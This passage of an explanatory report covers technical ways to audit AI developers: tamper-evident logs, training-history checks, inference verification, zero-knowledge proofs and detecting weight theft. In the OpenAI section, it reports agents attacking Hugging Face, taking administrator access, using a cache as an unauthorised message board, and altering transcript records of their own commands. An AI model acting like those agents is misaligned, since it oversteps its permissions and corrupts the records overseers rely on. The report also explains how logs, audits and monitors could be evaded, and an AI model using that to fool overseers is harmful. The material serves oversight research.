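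Their rules also prevent a forgery that exploits the shape of the tree. Otherwise, someone could present the two hashes that make up EF as a record. The logging software therefore puts a 0 in front of each record before hashing it, and a 1 in front of each pair of hashes.

Auditors may want to see every entry of one kind, such as every copy made of the weights. Crosby and Wallach flag individual records and mark every branch of the tree that contains a flagged record. The developer opens every marked branch and leaves the others closed, and the auditors can check that it has not held back a flagged record. This works only if the machine that wrote the record flagged it correctly.

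Tamper-evident logs reveal tampering only if someone checks them. Crosby and Wallach point out that a logger that knows a particular root will never be audited can tamper freely with the records behind it. With proofs of less than a kilobyte, auditors could reasonably check every root.

### Lessons from website certificates

The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. A criminal who tricks or hacks an authority into issuing a certificate for a bank's website can impersonate the bank. The bank can watch the logs for certificates it never requested, though the logs don't prevent the attack.

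Certificate Transparency also gives the authorities a reason to log every certificate they issue. Browsers are meant to reject any certificate that isn't in a log, and Google's Chrome applies a check of this kind. An AI developer could do something similar with the key service described earlier, which decrypts a model's weights only for approved servers. If the service also required an inclusion proof for the job, an unlogged job could get the weights only from an unencrypted copy.

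False entries would be harder to spot in an AI developer's log than in a certificate log. A bank knows which certificates it asked for, but outsiders do not know which jobs an AI developer intended to run. The developer's log would also be confidential, so far fewer people would be looking at it.

The designers of Certificate Transparency have become more cautious about what Merkle trees can do. Laurie (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, wrote that the trees "avoid the need to blindly trust logs". In an early draft of the update, Laurie explained that people could compare roots to detect a log that showed different things to different readers. In the later version, Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest log can get around the checks by doing this, and write that "it is necessary to treat each log as a trusted third party". Comparing roots still works, but only if somebody does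 it, and the later version leaves the remedies to other work.

The more recent *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from Google, Apple and Cloudflare among others, proposes making both logging and this comparison part of issuing a certificate. Each authority would keep a log of the certificates it issues, and other parties would check the log and add their own signatures.

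### Different logs for different readers

An AI developer could deceive auditors by keeping two versions of its eight-record log. In one version, the developer correctly writes in record 6 that 1,000 accelerators at Site C began a fine-tuning job. In the other, it writes that they began answering customers' questions. The server that reported the job receives a valid inclusion proof from the first version, and the auditors receive valid proofs from the second. The developer has signed the roots of both versions, and each version stays consistent with its own earlier records as it grows from day to day.

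Crosby and Wallach's remedy is to have the machines that submit records pass the signed roots on to several auditors. The auditors compare the roots and demand proof that each later version of the log only adds to the earlier one. This works only if at least one auditor is honest. Alternatively, the developer could publish its roots where everyone sees the same ones.

The developer could instead have independent witnesses sign every root. A witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after receiving a proof that the developer has only added to the log since then. It never needs to see the records. With a new root every minute, each witness would receive at most about 1.4 megabytes of proofs a day, so a university or a foreign government could easily act as one.

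The number of signatures required determines how many witnesses a cheat has to corrupt. If there are n witnesses and a valid root needs q signatures, two conflicting roots need 2q signatures between them, so at least 2q − n witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one corrupt witness could be enough. If four signatures are required, at least three witnesses have to be corrupt. The stricter rule makes the log easier to disrupt, because two witnesses can block a valid root by being offline or refusing to sign.

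If a developer signs two roots with different hashes for the same number of records, the signed roots are evidence that anyone can check without seeing the log. The developer would find it hard to blame a misunderstanding, although it could still claim that somebody had stolen its signing key. Cryptographers have asked for a similar public certificate of cheating in other settings.

### Stolen keys

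Someone who takes over a logging machine gets its current signing key. If the machine has always used the same key, the intruder can rewrite last week's entries and sign them again. Witnesses would notice a change to any root they had signed, but an isolated machine may go hours or days without contacting a witness.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for such a machine in the late 1990s. The machine begins with a secret key, A(0), and gives a copy to a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the current key to attach an authentication code to each entry. Immediately afterwards, it hashes the key to produce the next one and erases the old key:

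A(j + 1) = hash(A(j)).

Suppose a machine at Site B has written 500 entries when an engineer breaks into it. The engineer finds the key for the next entry, but can't run the hash backwards to recover the earlier keys. They can delete entry 200, which recorded them copying the weights, but can't write a replacement with a valid code. The trusted computer can calculate every key from A(0), so it will find the gap the next time it receives the log. A closing entry prevents the engineer from cutting off the end of a finished log and pretending it ended earlier.

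The method can't protect entries made after the break-in, since the engineer then controls what the machine writes. It also can't stop anyone from deleting entries. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing deletion takes physical means such as a write-once disk or a paper printout, and they mention an investigator who attached a printer to a network computer for that reason. They say a machine with a reliable connection should simply send each entry to the trusted computer as it is written.

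The shared starting key is a problem for an audit between rival governments because anyone who can check the codes can also forge them, so neither side could treat the log as neutral evidence. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter also object that the public can't verify logs of this type, and add that versions using digital signatures require a lot of computation from both the machine that writes the log and the party that checks it. A Merkle tree can reduce that computation, because a single signature on the root covers every entry written in the past minute.

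Signatures can use changing keys too. The developer could create a separate key pair for each day of the year and publish all the public keys in advance. The logging machine would erase each day's private key at midnight. This protects old entries from an engineer who breaks in later, but not from a developer that secretly copied the keys before installing them. Auditors who suspect the managers therefore have to rely on the roots they and the witnesses already hold.

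### Delay before an entry

A developer can also exploit the time between an event and its entry in the log. Certificate Transparency allows a delay for practical reasons. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the tree within a published maximum time. If the log later can't produce an inclusion proof, the timestamp is evidence against its operator.

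Suppose the invented developer had 24 hours to add each job to its log. Site C could complete the forbidden fine-tuning job considered earlier in about two and a half hours. The managers could then examine the model and still have most of a day to decide what to record. To prevent this, each server would have to get a signed receipt before starting a job, and the job's entry would have to appear in the tree within, say, ten minutes.

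The developer's own clock isn't enough to enforce the limit, because an administrator can set it back. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing the latest root at regular intervals in a public medium such as a newspaper. An entry covered by the root published at noon must have existed by noon. If it also contains the root published at 11:50, together with the witnesses' signatures, it must date from after 11:50. The two roots show when the entry was written, but the job it describes could have run the night before.

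### What an AI developer would record

There appears to be no agreed list of events for an AAL-4 log. The table gives one possible list for the invented developer. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that a training program saves as it runs.

| Event | What the entry contains | Who writes it | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job start | Job number, accelerators, stated purpose, person or AI agent that asked for it | Job scheduler, with a second entry from each server | At the scheduler, before it releases the accelerators |
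| Code and configuration | Hashes of the program, its settings and its list of training data | System that builds the program, with confirmation from the server | When the program is built and again when a server loads it |
| Checkpoint | Hashes of the new weights and the previous checkpoint, operations so far | Training program and storage system | As storage receives the file |
| Access to weights | File, user, destination, number of bytes | Storage system or key service | Before it releases the file or key |
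| Safeguard change | Hashes of the old and new settings, reason, approval | Configuration system, with signatures from two employees | Before the change takes effect |
| Deployment | Hashes of the weights, program and safeguards; sites and intended users | Release system, with confirmation from the servers | Before the first request |

The person or program whose work is recorded should not be able to write the only entry about it. Two systems therefore write most of these entries, since an engineer may control one of them. If the scheduler lists a job on 64 servers but 80 servers report it, auditors can investigate the discrepancy. Later, they can use the checkpoint hashes to test whether one set of weights led to the next.

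An entry also has to identify who acted, which is harder when AI agents do the work. *AI Identity* cites a finding that 45.6 percent of organizations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9 percent give them their own identities. If 50 agents share a key, auditors can't tell from a valid signature which one copied the weights. Newer systems issue a short-lived certificate to each running program. Auditors can use it to identify which program made a request, but not to predict what the program will do next.

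To keep trade secrets from outsiders, the developer can log a cryptographic commitment to each entry and keep the full text, which it shows to auditors on request. If the developer claims to have lost the text, the auditors at least know that an entry is missing. The three sites could also record one another's latest roots, a way of linking logs that Schneier and Kelsey describe. An administrator at Site C would then find it difficult to alter past entries without help at Sites A and B, but the company's managers, who control all three sites, could arrange that help.

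Computing power is unlikely to be an obstacle. If every server sent one entry every ten minutes, the log would receive about 21 entries per second and reach a billion in about a year and a half. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events per second on a single processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

### Entries that are false or missing

A tamper-evident log can show that nobody changed an entry after it was made, but not that the entry was true or that the developer recorded everything. John Kelsey similarly wrote that such logs only work "if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written" (quoted in Travis H., 2006, *Interesting bit of a quote*, cryptography mailing list).

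A tamper-evident log can preserve an entry that was false when it was made. Suppose the scheduler records that 1,000 accelerators at Site B are answering customers' questions with an approved program, when they are actually spending 49 hours on the forbidden fine-tuning job. The entry goes into the tree on time, five witnesses sign the root, and the auditors receive a valid inclusion proof. To expose the false entry, the auditors need evidence from another source, such as a chip report, or they could rerun some of the recorded work.

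The developer could also leave the job out of the log. If a technician starts the same 125 servers from another drive, neither the scheduler nor the usual software records anything. Every proof the auditors request is still valid, because inclusion proofs cover only records that exist and the proof of growth shows only that nobody has removed an entry.

Requiring regular entries makes omissions harder to hide. If every server must report every ten minutes, even when idle, the 125 servers would leave a gap of about 36,000 entries during the job. The developer would have to fill it with false entries, which a network tap or another independent record might contradict. This check doesn't work for servers that were never declared, because no entries are expected from them.

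Copies of the weights could also go unrecorded. An engineer who plugs a drive directly into a server might bypass the monitored storage system.

### The records behind an investigation at OpenAI

An investigation in August 2026 had to rely on records that were not designed for outside auditors. The previous month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they could establish. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months.

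OpenAI held all the main records and supplied them on request. The investigators had no direct access to its infrastructure, so they could not search for records themselves. OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from the published report.

The investigators worked from two large collections. The first came from a cache of downloaded software that the agents had used as a message board without permission. Its 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI said it had not redacted them, and the investigators saw no sign that it had.

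The investigators could partly check whether the transcripts were complete. At first OpenAI gave them about 285, mostly selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages related to the attack, they could trace only three to a transcript. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

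OpenAI responded with a broader set, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and a likely source for six more. METR concluded that the agents in the set had produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of it. With one untraced message in a sample of 100, the agents missing from the set could still account for nearly 5 percent of the messages.

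This test worked because the messages and transcripts came from different systems. It could not reveal a message missing from the copy of the board. By July 19, agents had gained administrator access to the machines running the cache, and OpenAI copied the data on July 20. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the board, but could not rule it out. If outside witnesses had held a root from July 13, the investigators could have tested whether anyone had changed or deleted the entries it covered.

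The transcripts had other gaps. They gave approximate start and end times for each agent, but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated those times from moments when an agent saw a clock, and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Records of some activity disappeared when the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents ran, were reset. One agent wrote that it had seen messages under its own name that it could not remember sending.

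Some entries were also false when they were made, so a hash of the transcript would not have exposed them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, agents had altered what the record showed about their commands. In one case the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" because a hidden process had replaced the command. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests.

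Agents also edited log files inside their containers, but this did not affect the transcripts, which a separate mechanism recorded.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long, so people could read only a small part of them. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, do most of the reading. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. Auditors of a log with a billion entries would face the same difficulty.

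OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If a witnessed log of job starts had given each one a numbered entry, the investigators could have asked for any transcript by number and known if OpenAI failed to produce it. They would still have had no list of the files that agents exchanged through outside services, which never passed through the cache.

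## Tracing a model from its training to its use

A log can show that a training run took place and when each checkpoint reached storage. Auditors also need to know whether the declared run produced those checkpoints, and whether the model now answering users came from the last one. A model card, which describes a model's training data, intended uses and test results, is the closest thing most models have to an identity document. *AI Identity* notes that a card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

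### A signed history of one model

Suppose the invented developer trains its trillion-weight model using 10²⁶ operations, which would keep all 100,000 accelerators busy for about 29 days. Before the run, it commits to hashes of the training program, its settings, the data and the initial weights, which are normally random numbers. It divides the run into 1,000 segments of 10²³ operations and saves a checkpoint after each one, about every 42 minutes.

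The training system signs a record for every segment, linking the two checkpoint hashes in the log to the code and data used between them. Software companies sign similar build records to show which source code and tools produced a finished program. The training records form a chain, because segment 417 has to start from the checkpoint that segment 416 produced.

To restart training from a checkpoint, auditors need both the weights and the optimizer state, a set of running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight. If each checkpoint takes up 10 terabytes with both included, the full set of 1,000 takes up 10 petabytes, or about 500 large hard drives.

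The record of a model's history has to continue after training, because developers often quantize the finished weights, storing them in fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. At four bits per weight instead of 16, the model would shrink from two terabytes to half a terabyte and have a different hash. The developer therefore needs to record the conversion program and both hashes. Auditors can then rerun the conversion, which takes little compute.

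A developer could sign a false history, so auditors have to test whether the recorded steps lead from one checkpoint to the next.

### Recomputing a sample of the run

The most direct test is to repeat the training, but repeating the entire run would take far too much computing power to do often. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) note in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government would need as much computing power for such audits as every AI developer combined. Auditors can instead repeat a random sample of segments, drawn after the developer has committed to all the checkpoints. For each segment, they load the starting checkpoint, run the declared program on the declared data, and compare the result with the next checkpoint.

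The sampling formula used for chip inspections also applies to segments. If ten of the 1,000 segments are false, recomputing 100 gives a 65 percent chance of finding at least one. The table shows the cost of raising that chance to 95 percent, assuming an accelerator rents for $2 an hour.

| False segments among 1,000 | Segments to recompute for a 95% chance | Share of the original run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
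| 100 | About 30 | 3% | $4 million |
| 10 | About 260 | 26% | $36 million |
| 1 | 950 | 95% | $132 million |

Auditors can spend less if they only need to deter cheating. Any chance of detection above 5 percent would be enough to deter the cheat considered earlier. If ten segments are false, auditors can reach that chance by recomputing only six, at a cost of about $800,000. But the forbidden fine-tuning job of 7 × 10²² operations would fit inside a single segment, and a sample of 100 segments has only a 10 percent chance of including it.

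Auditors also have to decide how closely the checkpoints must match, because two honest runs on the same data usually end with slightly different weights. Choi and colleagues use a relative error from earlier work, which divides the distance between the reported and recomputed checkpoints by the average distance the two have moved from the starting checkpoint. For example, if both moved 10 units and ended 0.4 units apart, the error is 4 percent. If honest reruns differ by up to 5 percent, auditors would accept this result, and a dishonest developer could hide any change that keeps the error below 5 percent.

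### Proof of learning and the attacks on it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed this way of checking to help settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief who copies a model has the final weights but no record of the training that produced them. The real owner can therefore prove the work by supplying checkpoints, the data used between them, signatures of that data, and the training settings. A verifier then repeats selected training steps. The method was supposed to add little overhead to training, and checking the proof should ideally take less computing power than producing it.

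Other researchers soon found ways to forge the training history. One method starts with initial weights that look random but are already close to the stolen model. Another creates or reorders training data so that each step moves the weights in a direction the attacker chose. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) added to this criticism.

An AI developer under audit is also harder to guard against than a thief. Proof of learning only has to defeat forgers who use less computing power than the original training run, since a forger who needs more might as well train a model honestly. A developer hiding forbidden data may be willing to use more. Choi and colleagues therefore defined a stricter goal, proof of training data, which has to withstand any computationally feasible forgery. They say their own methods are not provably robust and offer them as a starting point.

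They defend against the two forgeries described above by taking the choice of initial weights and data order away from the developer. The developer hashes every item in the data set, joins the hashes to a random number, and hashes the result to produce a seed that determines both. If the developer changes one letter in one document, the seed changes and the documents are put in an unrelated order. The developer can't design a document to push the weights in a useful direction because it doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches that document.

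The other main defense relies on the way language models briefly memorize text they have just seen. The "loss" measures how badly a model predicts a passage. Choi and colleagues calculate a memorization score by subtracting the loss on a training passage from the average loss on text the model has never seen. If the average is 3.2 and the loss on the passage is 3.0, the score is 0.2. In an honest run, the score jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the passage and then gradually falls.

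The jump in memorization helps expose invented checkpoints. In a "gluing" attack, a developer joins the beginning of one run to the end of another to hide what the second model learned earlier. The weights change abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints show no memorization of the data from before it. The developer can smooth out the change in weights by adding checkpoints that average the two sets in different proportions, but these lack the expected jumps in memorization.

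Checking 1 percent of the data in every segment takes about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training. For the invented developer's run, that would cost about $1.8 million. Most of the experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved 18 times. The effect also appeared in published checkpoints of models with up to a billion weights. It was stronger in larger models but seemed weaker near the end of training. A model with a trillion weights is a thousand times larger than the largest of these, so auditors would have to test the method again before relying on it.

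Recomputation can find secret additions to the data, which memorization tests can't because the auditors don't know which passages to test. When Choi and colleagues enlarged one segment by 50 percent with text of the same kind, or by 5 percent with computer code, rerunning the segment exposed the difference. The additions also caused an unusually large change in the weights, which auditors could use to choose a segment to rerun. A developer could hide that change by leaving out some of the declared data at the same time, although the memorization test was good at detecting omissions.

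A modest addition to a few segments would still escape detection, as would some small changes to the weights that insert a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a secret phrase can trigger. The seed also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts at a task become its training data and nobody can hash them before the run. This gap has become more serious since 2023, as developers now use reinforcement learning heavily in the later stages of training.

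### Newer checks on training

Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to make the checks finer and recompute smaller pieces of training. *OVIG* (2026) criticizes many replay methods for reducing an interval of training to a single distance between its endpoints. It proposes checks based on gradients, the values a training program uses to adjust each weight. It also says that bit-for-bit replay is difficult in software optimized for speed.

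*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a provider to fine-tune or run a model. AFTUNE divides the model's sequence of layers into blocks and records the values that pass between blocks, along with their hashes. The customer picks a block and recomputes it in a trusted execution environment. For a model with 100 equal-sized layers in blocks of ten, the customer would load only about a tenth of the weights. The customer still has to trust that environment, despite the physical attacks described earlier.

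Choi and colleagues suggest another way to reduce how much the auditors must recompute. The developer reruns a chosen segment on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often, and the auditors choose which of the resulting smaller pieces to recompute. If the developer divided a segment into 100 pieces, the auditors could recompute one in about 42 minutes with 1,000 accelerators. But a false step might be in only one of the 100 pieces, so recomputing a single piece gives much weaker evidence than recomputing the whole segment.

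### Why the same model can give different answers

Once auditors have traced the training history to an approved set of weights, they need to show that these weights produce the answers users receive. Comparing those answers with answers from the auditors' own copy is unreliable, because copies of the same weights often give different answers to the same question.

A language model can give different outputs for the same input, in part by design. The model scores each possible next token, and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. The random numbers come from a seed, so auditors who know the seed can reproduce them.

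Rounding causes subtler differences. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 has no effect. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Accelerators keep more digits but have the same problem. They split long sums among many circuits, which can combine the parts in different orders.

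The order can depend on how busy the server is. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and its software may divide up the sums differently for a batch of four than for a batch of 12. Many large models send each token to a few specialized subnetworks, called experts. If each expert can take only a limited number of tokens, other users' requests can also affect which experts process a given token.

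When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers gave a model with 235 billion weights the same input 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different outputs.

### Checking answers with a shared seed

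Karvonen and colleagues avoid this divergence by having the auditors feed the question and the provider's finished answer into their own copy of the model. At each position, the copy calculates which token it would have chosen after the same preceding text, using the same random numbers. This is often three to five times faster than generating an answer, because the copy can process all the positions at once.

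The provider and the auditors chose the same token more than 98 percent of the time. Where they differed, Karvonen and colleagues measure how far the provider's token scored below the auditors' token. If the auditors' token scored 7.31 and the provider's 7.30, rounding could explain the difference, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious. They average the gaps over many tokens and compare that average with the one from honest machines.

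The method could almost perfectly distinguish a model quantized to four bits from the original after 300 tokens. A second method, which compares compressed samples of the model's internal values, needed only two tokens. But it doesn't check how the provider chose the output text, so a dishonest provider could write any text, run the model over it, and submit genuine internal values.

Differences in hardware weaken the first method. When honest providers of a 30-billion-parameter model could use either of two types of accelerator, the auditors had to allow for more variation, which made it harder to detect a small change in how randomly the software chose tokens.

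Companies have commercial reasons to want such checks. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. They also report that some companies' versions of the open model Kimi K2 were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version in how they used software tools.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

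A related paper uses the same approach against theft of a model's weights. An attacker who controls a server can hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers by choosing between plausible words. For example, "large" might stand for 0 and "big" for 1. Hiding a message in innocent-looking text is called steganography, and a human reader probably wouldn't notice it.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check in which a separate server recomputes answers and flags tokens that the approved model was unlikely to choose with the given seed. An attacker then has far fewer tokens to choose from when hiding stolen data in the answers. In tests on a 30-billion-weight model, the share of traffic that could carry hidden data fell below 0.5 percent. The paper estimates that stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes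 of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

If the same reduction applied at the invented developer's Site A, which has a limit of 10 megabytes per second, smuggling the two-terabyte model out in its answers would take about 460 days instead of 56 hours. The rate of false alarms is less clear, because the paper's abstract gives it as below 1 in 100 and the main text as 1 in 10,000. The difference would affect how many alarms an operator had to investigate. The method also doesn't cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behavior.

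*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that in May 2026 Rinberg presented work on a prototype that overcomes the problem of differing outputs, but it gives no measurements from the prototype. The published results still come from the 2025 paper.

### Matching every bit

If auditors tolerate any rounding differences, a developer may be able to hide some cheating within them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that auditors often don't need this tolerance. He ran models repeatedly on rented Nvidia accelerators with ordinary, unmodified software. The results were bit-for-bit identical as long as he kept the accelerator type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of work among chips the same. Different physical chips of the same type also produced identical results.

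The exceptions came from "atomic" additions, in which parallel parts of a calculation add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya traced these additions to particular programs for unpacking quantized weights. One model's results varied with one such program but were identical with another.

Auditors therefore need a record of five things:

1. the type of accelerator
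2. the exact weights, in the format used to run them
3. how the developer divided the model among accelerators
4. the software versions and any custom code
5. the batch size each time data passed through the model

Most of the settings needed to repeat a calculation rarely change. Recording the batch size adds one number per pass, though some servers also need to record the length of each request. The developer can hash the values near the end of the calculation instead of storing all the intermediate values. Auditors can then repeat the calculation and check whether they get the same hash.

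Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the accelerators' rounding on ordinary processors, so auditors wouldn't need the same chips as the developer. He tested it on a model with 4 billion weights. For the more complicated of the two main kinds of calculation, the program matched all 71 million values he compared on a 4,000-token text. It does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models, although several of these gave identical results when he ran them repeatedly on real accelerators.

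Checking for an exact match can also expose extra work. If a server reports a batch of eight requests but secretly adds a ninth, the larger batch may change the rounding in the other eight. But when the model was reading more than about 4,000 tokens of text, batch size stopped affecting the results, so a secret request would leave no trace in them. It would also leave no trace with software that gives identical results for every batch size, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built for its V4 models. Cankaya notes that an agreement could require developers to use software whose results still vary with batch size.

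His cost estimate is low because auditors only need a sample. If a share p of the recorded answers is false, checking k of them at random finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Checking 3,200 answers a day gives a 96 percent chance of catching a developer that falsifies one in 1,000, however many answers it produces. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, these checks would take about three server processors, or 30 if imitating the rounding makes the work ten times slower. His most demanding case, with ten times as many checks and much longer texts, would take about 2,750 processors with the same tenfold slowdown.

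Rare cheating is much harder to find. Suppose the hypothetical developer gives 100 million answers a day and uses an unapproved model for 1,000 of them. A daily sample of 3,200 answers has a 3 percent chance of including at least one of these on a given day, and a 62 percent chance over 30 days.

Cankaya's experiments covered only inference. Training also requires calculating how to change the weights, and some popular programs use atomic additions for this. He says alternatives exist and that leading developers already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce. If so, the obstacle to exact replay that *OVIG* describes may become less serious, and auditors could use a pass-or-fail test instead of the 5 percent tolerance in the earlier example.

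### From experiments to working services

As one of its "moonshot" security projects, Anthropic originally promised a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs in a way that tied them to a specific set of weights. In an October 19, 2026, update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it has built a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that outputs come from particular weights.

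While developing the prototype, Anthropic began signing all its internal token traffic. It says this has caught one extremely rare, harmless fault. Signing alone doesn't show which weights produced a token, so the prototype has to check that separately. Anthropic now prefers the term "inference verification" because it thinks "provable inference" suggests too narrow an approach.

The update is the clearest sign that a leading developer can run such a check on a working service. But it doesn't give the error rate, the share of traffic checked or the method, and the company was checking itself. An outside auditor would still need access to the weights and a trustworthy record of what the service sent.

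That record can't include everything that passes between chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that a network tap storing all its data could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so taps would have to keep random samples for later recomputation. The model's finished answers take up far less space, and the developer could commit to all of them.

Hardware attestation could supply part of the evidence without recomputation. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) specifies a signed certificate for each answer that records the time, device and software version, along with hashes of the question, answer and weights. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) would extend such records to filters and token-sampling settings. Auditors need this information to check the claim that safeguards are on.

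Customers can't yet get this evidence from most large providers. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers inference in a trusted execution environment through its programming interface, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document such a service. It estimates that companies could meet a legal requirement within two or three years by adapting equipment they already have.

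### Zero-knowledge proofs

Recomputation requires access to the weights and the users' text, which a developer may not want to show a rival government's auditors. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it.

A common illustration of a zero-knowledge proof uses two balls, one red and one green, and a color-blind friend who thinks they are identical. The friend hides them, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether they were swapped. Someone who couldn't see a difference would guess right half the time, so their chance of getting 20 right in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

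The developer first publishes a commitment to an AI model's weights. It then expresses the model's calculation as a set of equations and commits to the intermediate values. The auditors test the equations at random points. A false calculation would give a different curve from the true one, and two different curves of this kind can cross at only a limited number of points. If they cross at 1,000 points and the auditors pick one point at random from 10¹⁸, the chance of missing the difference is 1 in 10¹⁵. Further cryptography hides the weights during the test.

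Making the proof takes far longer than running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested a leading system, zkLLM, on the 7-billion-weight model Llama-2-7B. The proof took 388 seconds to make and 2.4 seconds to check. For the 13-billion-weight version, Karvonen and colleagues cite 803 seconds to make the proof, plus 986 seconds to produce the commitment. Another system needed 2,646 seconds per token on Llama-2-7B.

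At these speeds, they say, proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. The developer might instead prove a single pass over the finished answer, like the one auditors make when they recompute it, which could take much less time.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving the main operations of a 13-billion-weight model on a 512-token text took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, proving took 41 to 59 seconds. The researchers measured the operations separately, so these are not times for a complete audit. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a proof for one 512-token text would take nearly three hours on the invented developer's model.

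zkLLMPoT proves how well a finished checkpoint does on a test, not how the developer trained it, although the name is short for a zero-knowledge proof of training. The auditors choose the type of test, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditors then reveal the questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to them. This could let auditors run a secret safety test without seeing the weights, but a model trained on forbidden data might still pass.

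Proving the training itself takes much more computation. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image-recognition network. At that rate, the 18,000 steps in the GPT-2 experiment by Choi and colleagues would take about six months to prove, and GPT-2 is a more demanding model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms it examines.

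Researchers are looking for statements that take less computation to prove. *ZKPROV* (2025) aims to link a model's answers to an authorized data set without proving every training step, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies proofs to fine-tuning, which involves far less computation. Groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are studying proofs of how much computation a training run used, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*.

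Proofs of inference are improving faster. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately, which lets many machines work on one proof at once. Each layer's proof is only a few kilobytes. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) says its framework can support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, with a proof whose size doesn't grow with the model. A small proof is quick to send and check but may still take a long time to make. The workshop account calls real-time proofs for leading models increasingly plausible "in coming years".

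*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that gives up some certainty for speed. The provider commits to all the model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds, and the customer checks one path through the network. A single check can miss an error outside that path, so the method suits an auditor who makes many random checks and can punish cheating.

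Rounding also complicates zero-knowledge proofs. These proofs work with whole numbers, so Liang and colleagues convert the weights first. The proof then applies to the converted copy, so auditors need separate evidence that the model serving users behaves the same way.

### Judging a model from its answers alone

Outsiders can also try to recognize a model by its behavior, without the developer's help. In one such black-box test, described by Karvonen and colleagues, auditors collect answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then check whether the two sets differ statistically. In another, they rank one answer from the service against about 100 from their own copy. If the models are the same, the service's answers should rank high, middle and low equally often.

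Such fingerprinting takes few resources and can catch a provider that has quietly substituted a smaller model. But many different answers are statistically plausible, which leaves more room for manipulation than a shared seed does. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* argues that black-box observation generally can't establish what caused a change in behavior. For example, a new tone might come from fine-tuning, a hidden instruction or a filter. A developer that recognizes the auditors' accounts can route their queries to the approved model and everyone else's to a different one. Outsiders also can't query a model that the company uses only internally.

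| Method | What auditors have to trust | Cost | Readiness in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box fingerprinting | The service treats them like other users | Low; some tests need a trusted copy of the model | Usable now on public services |
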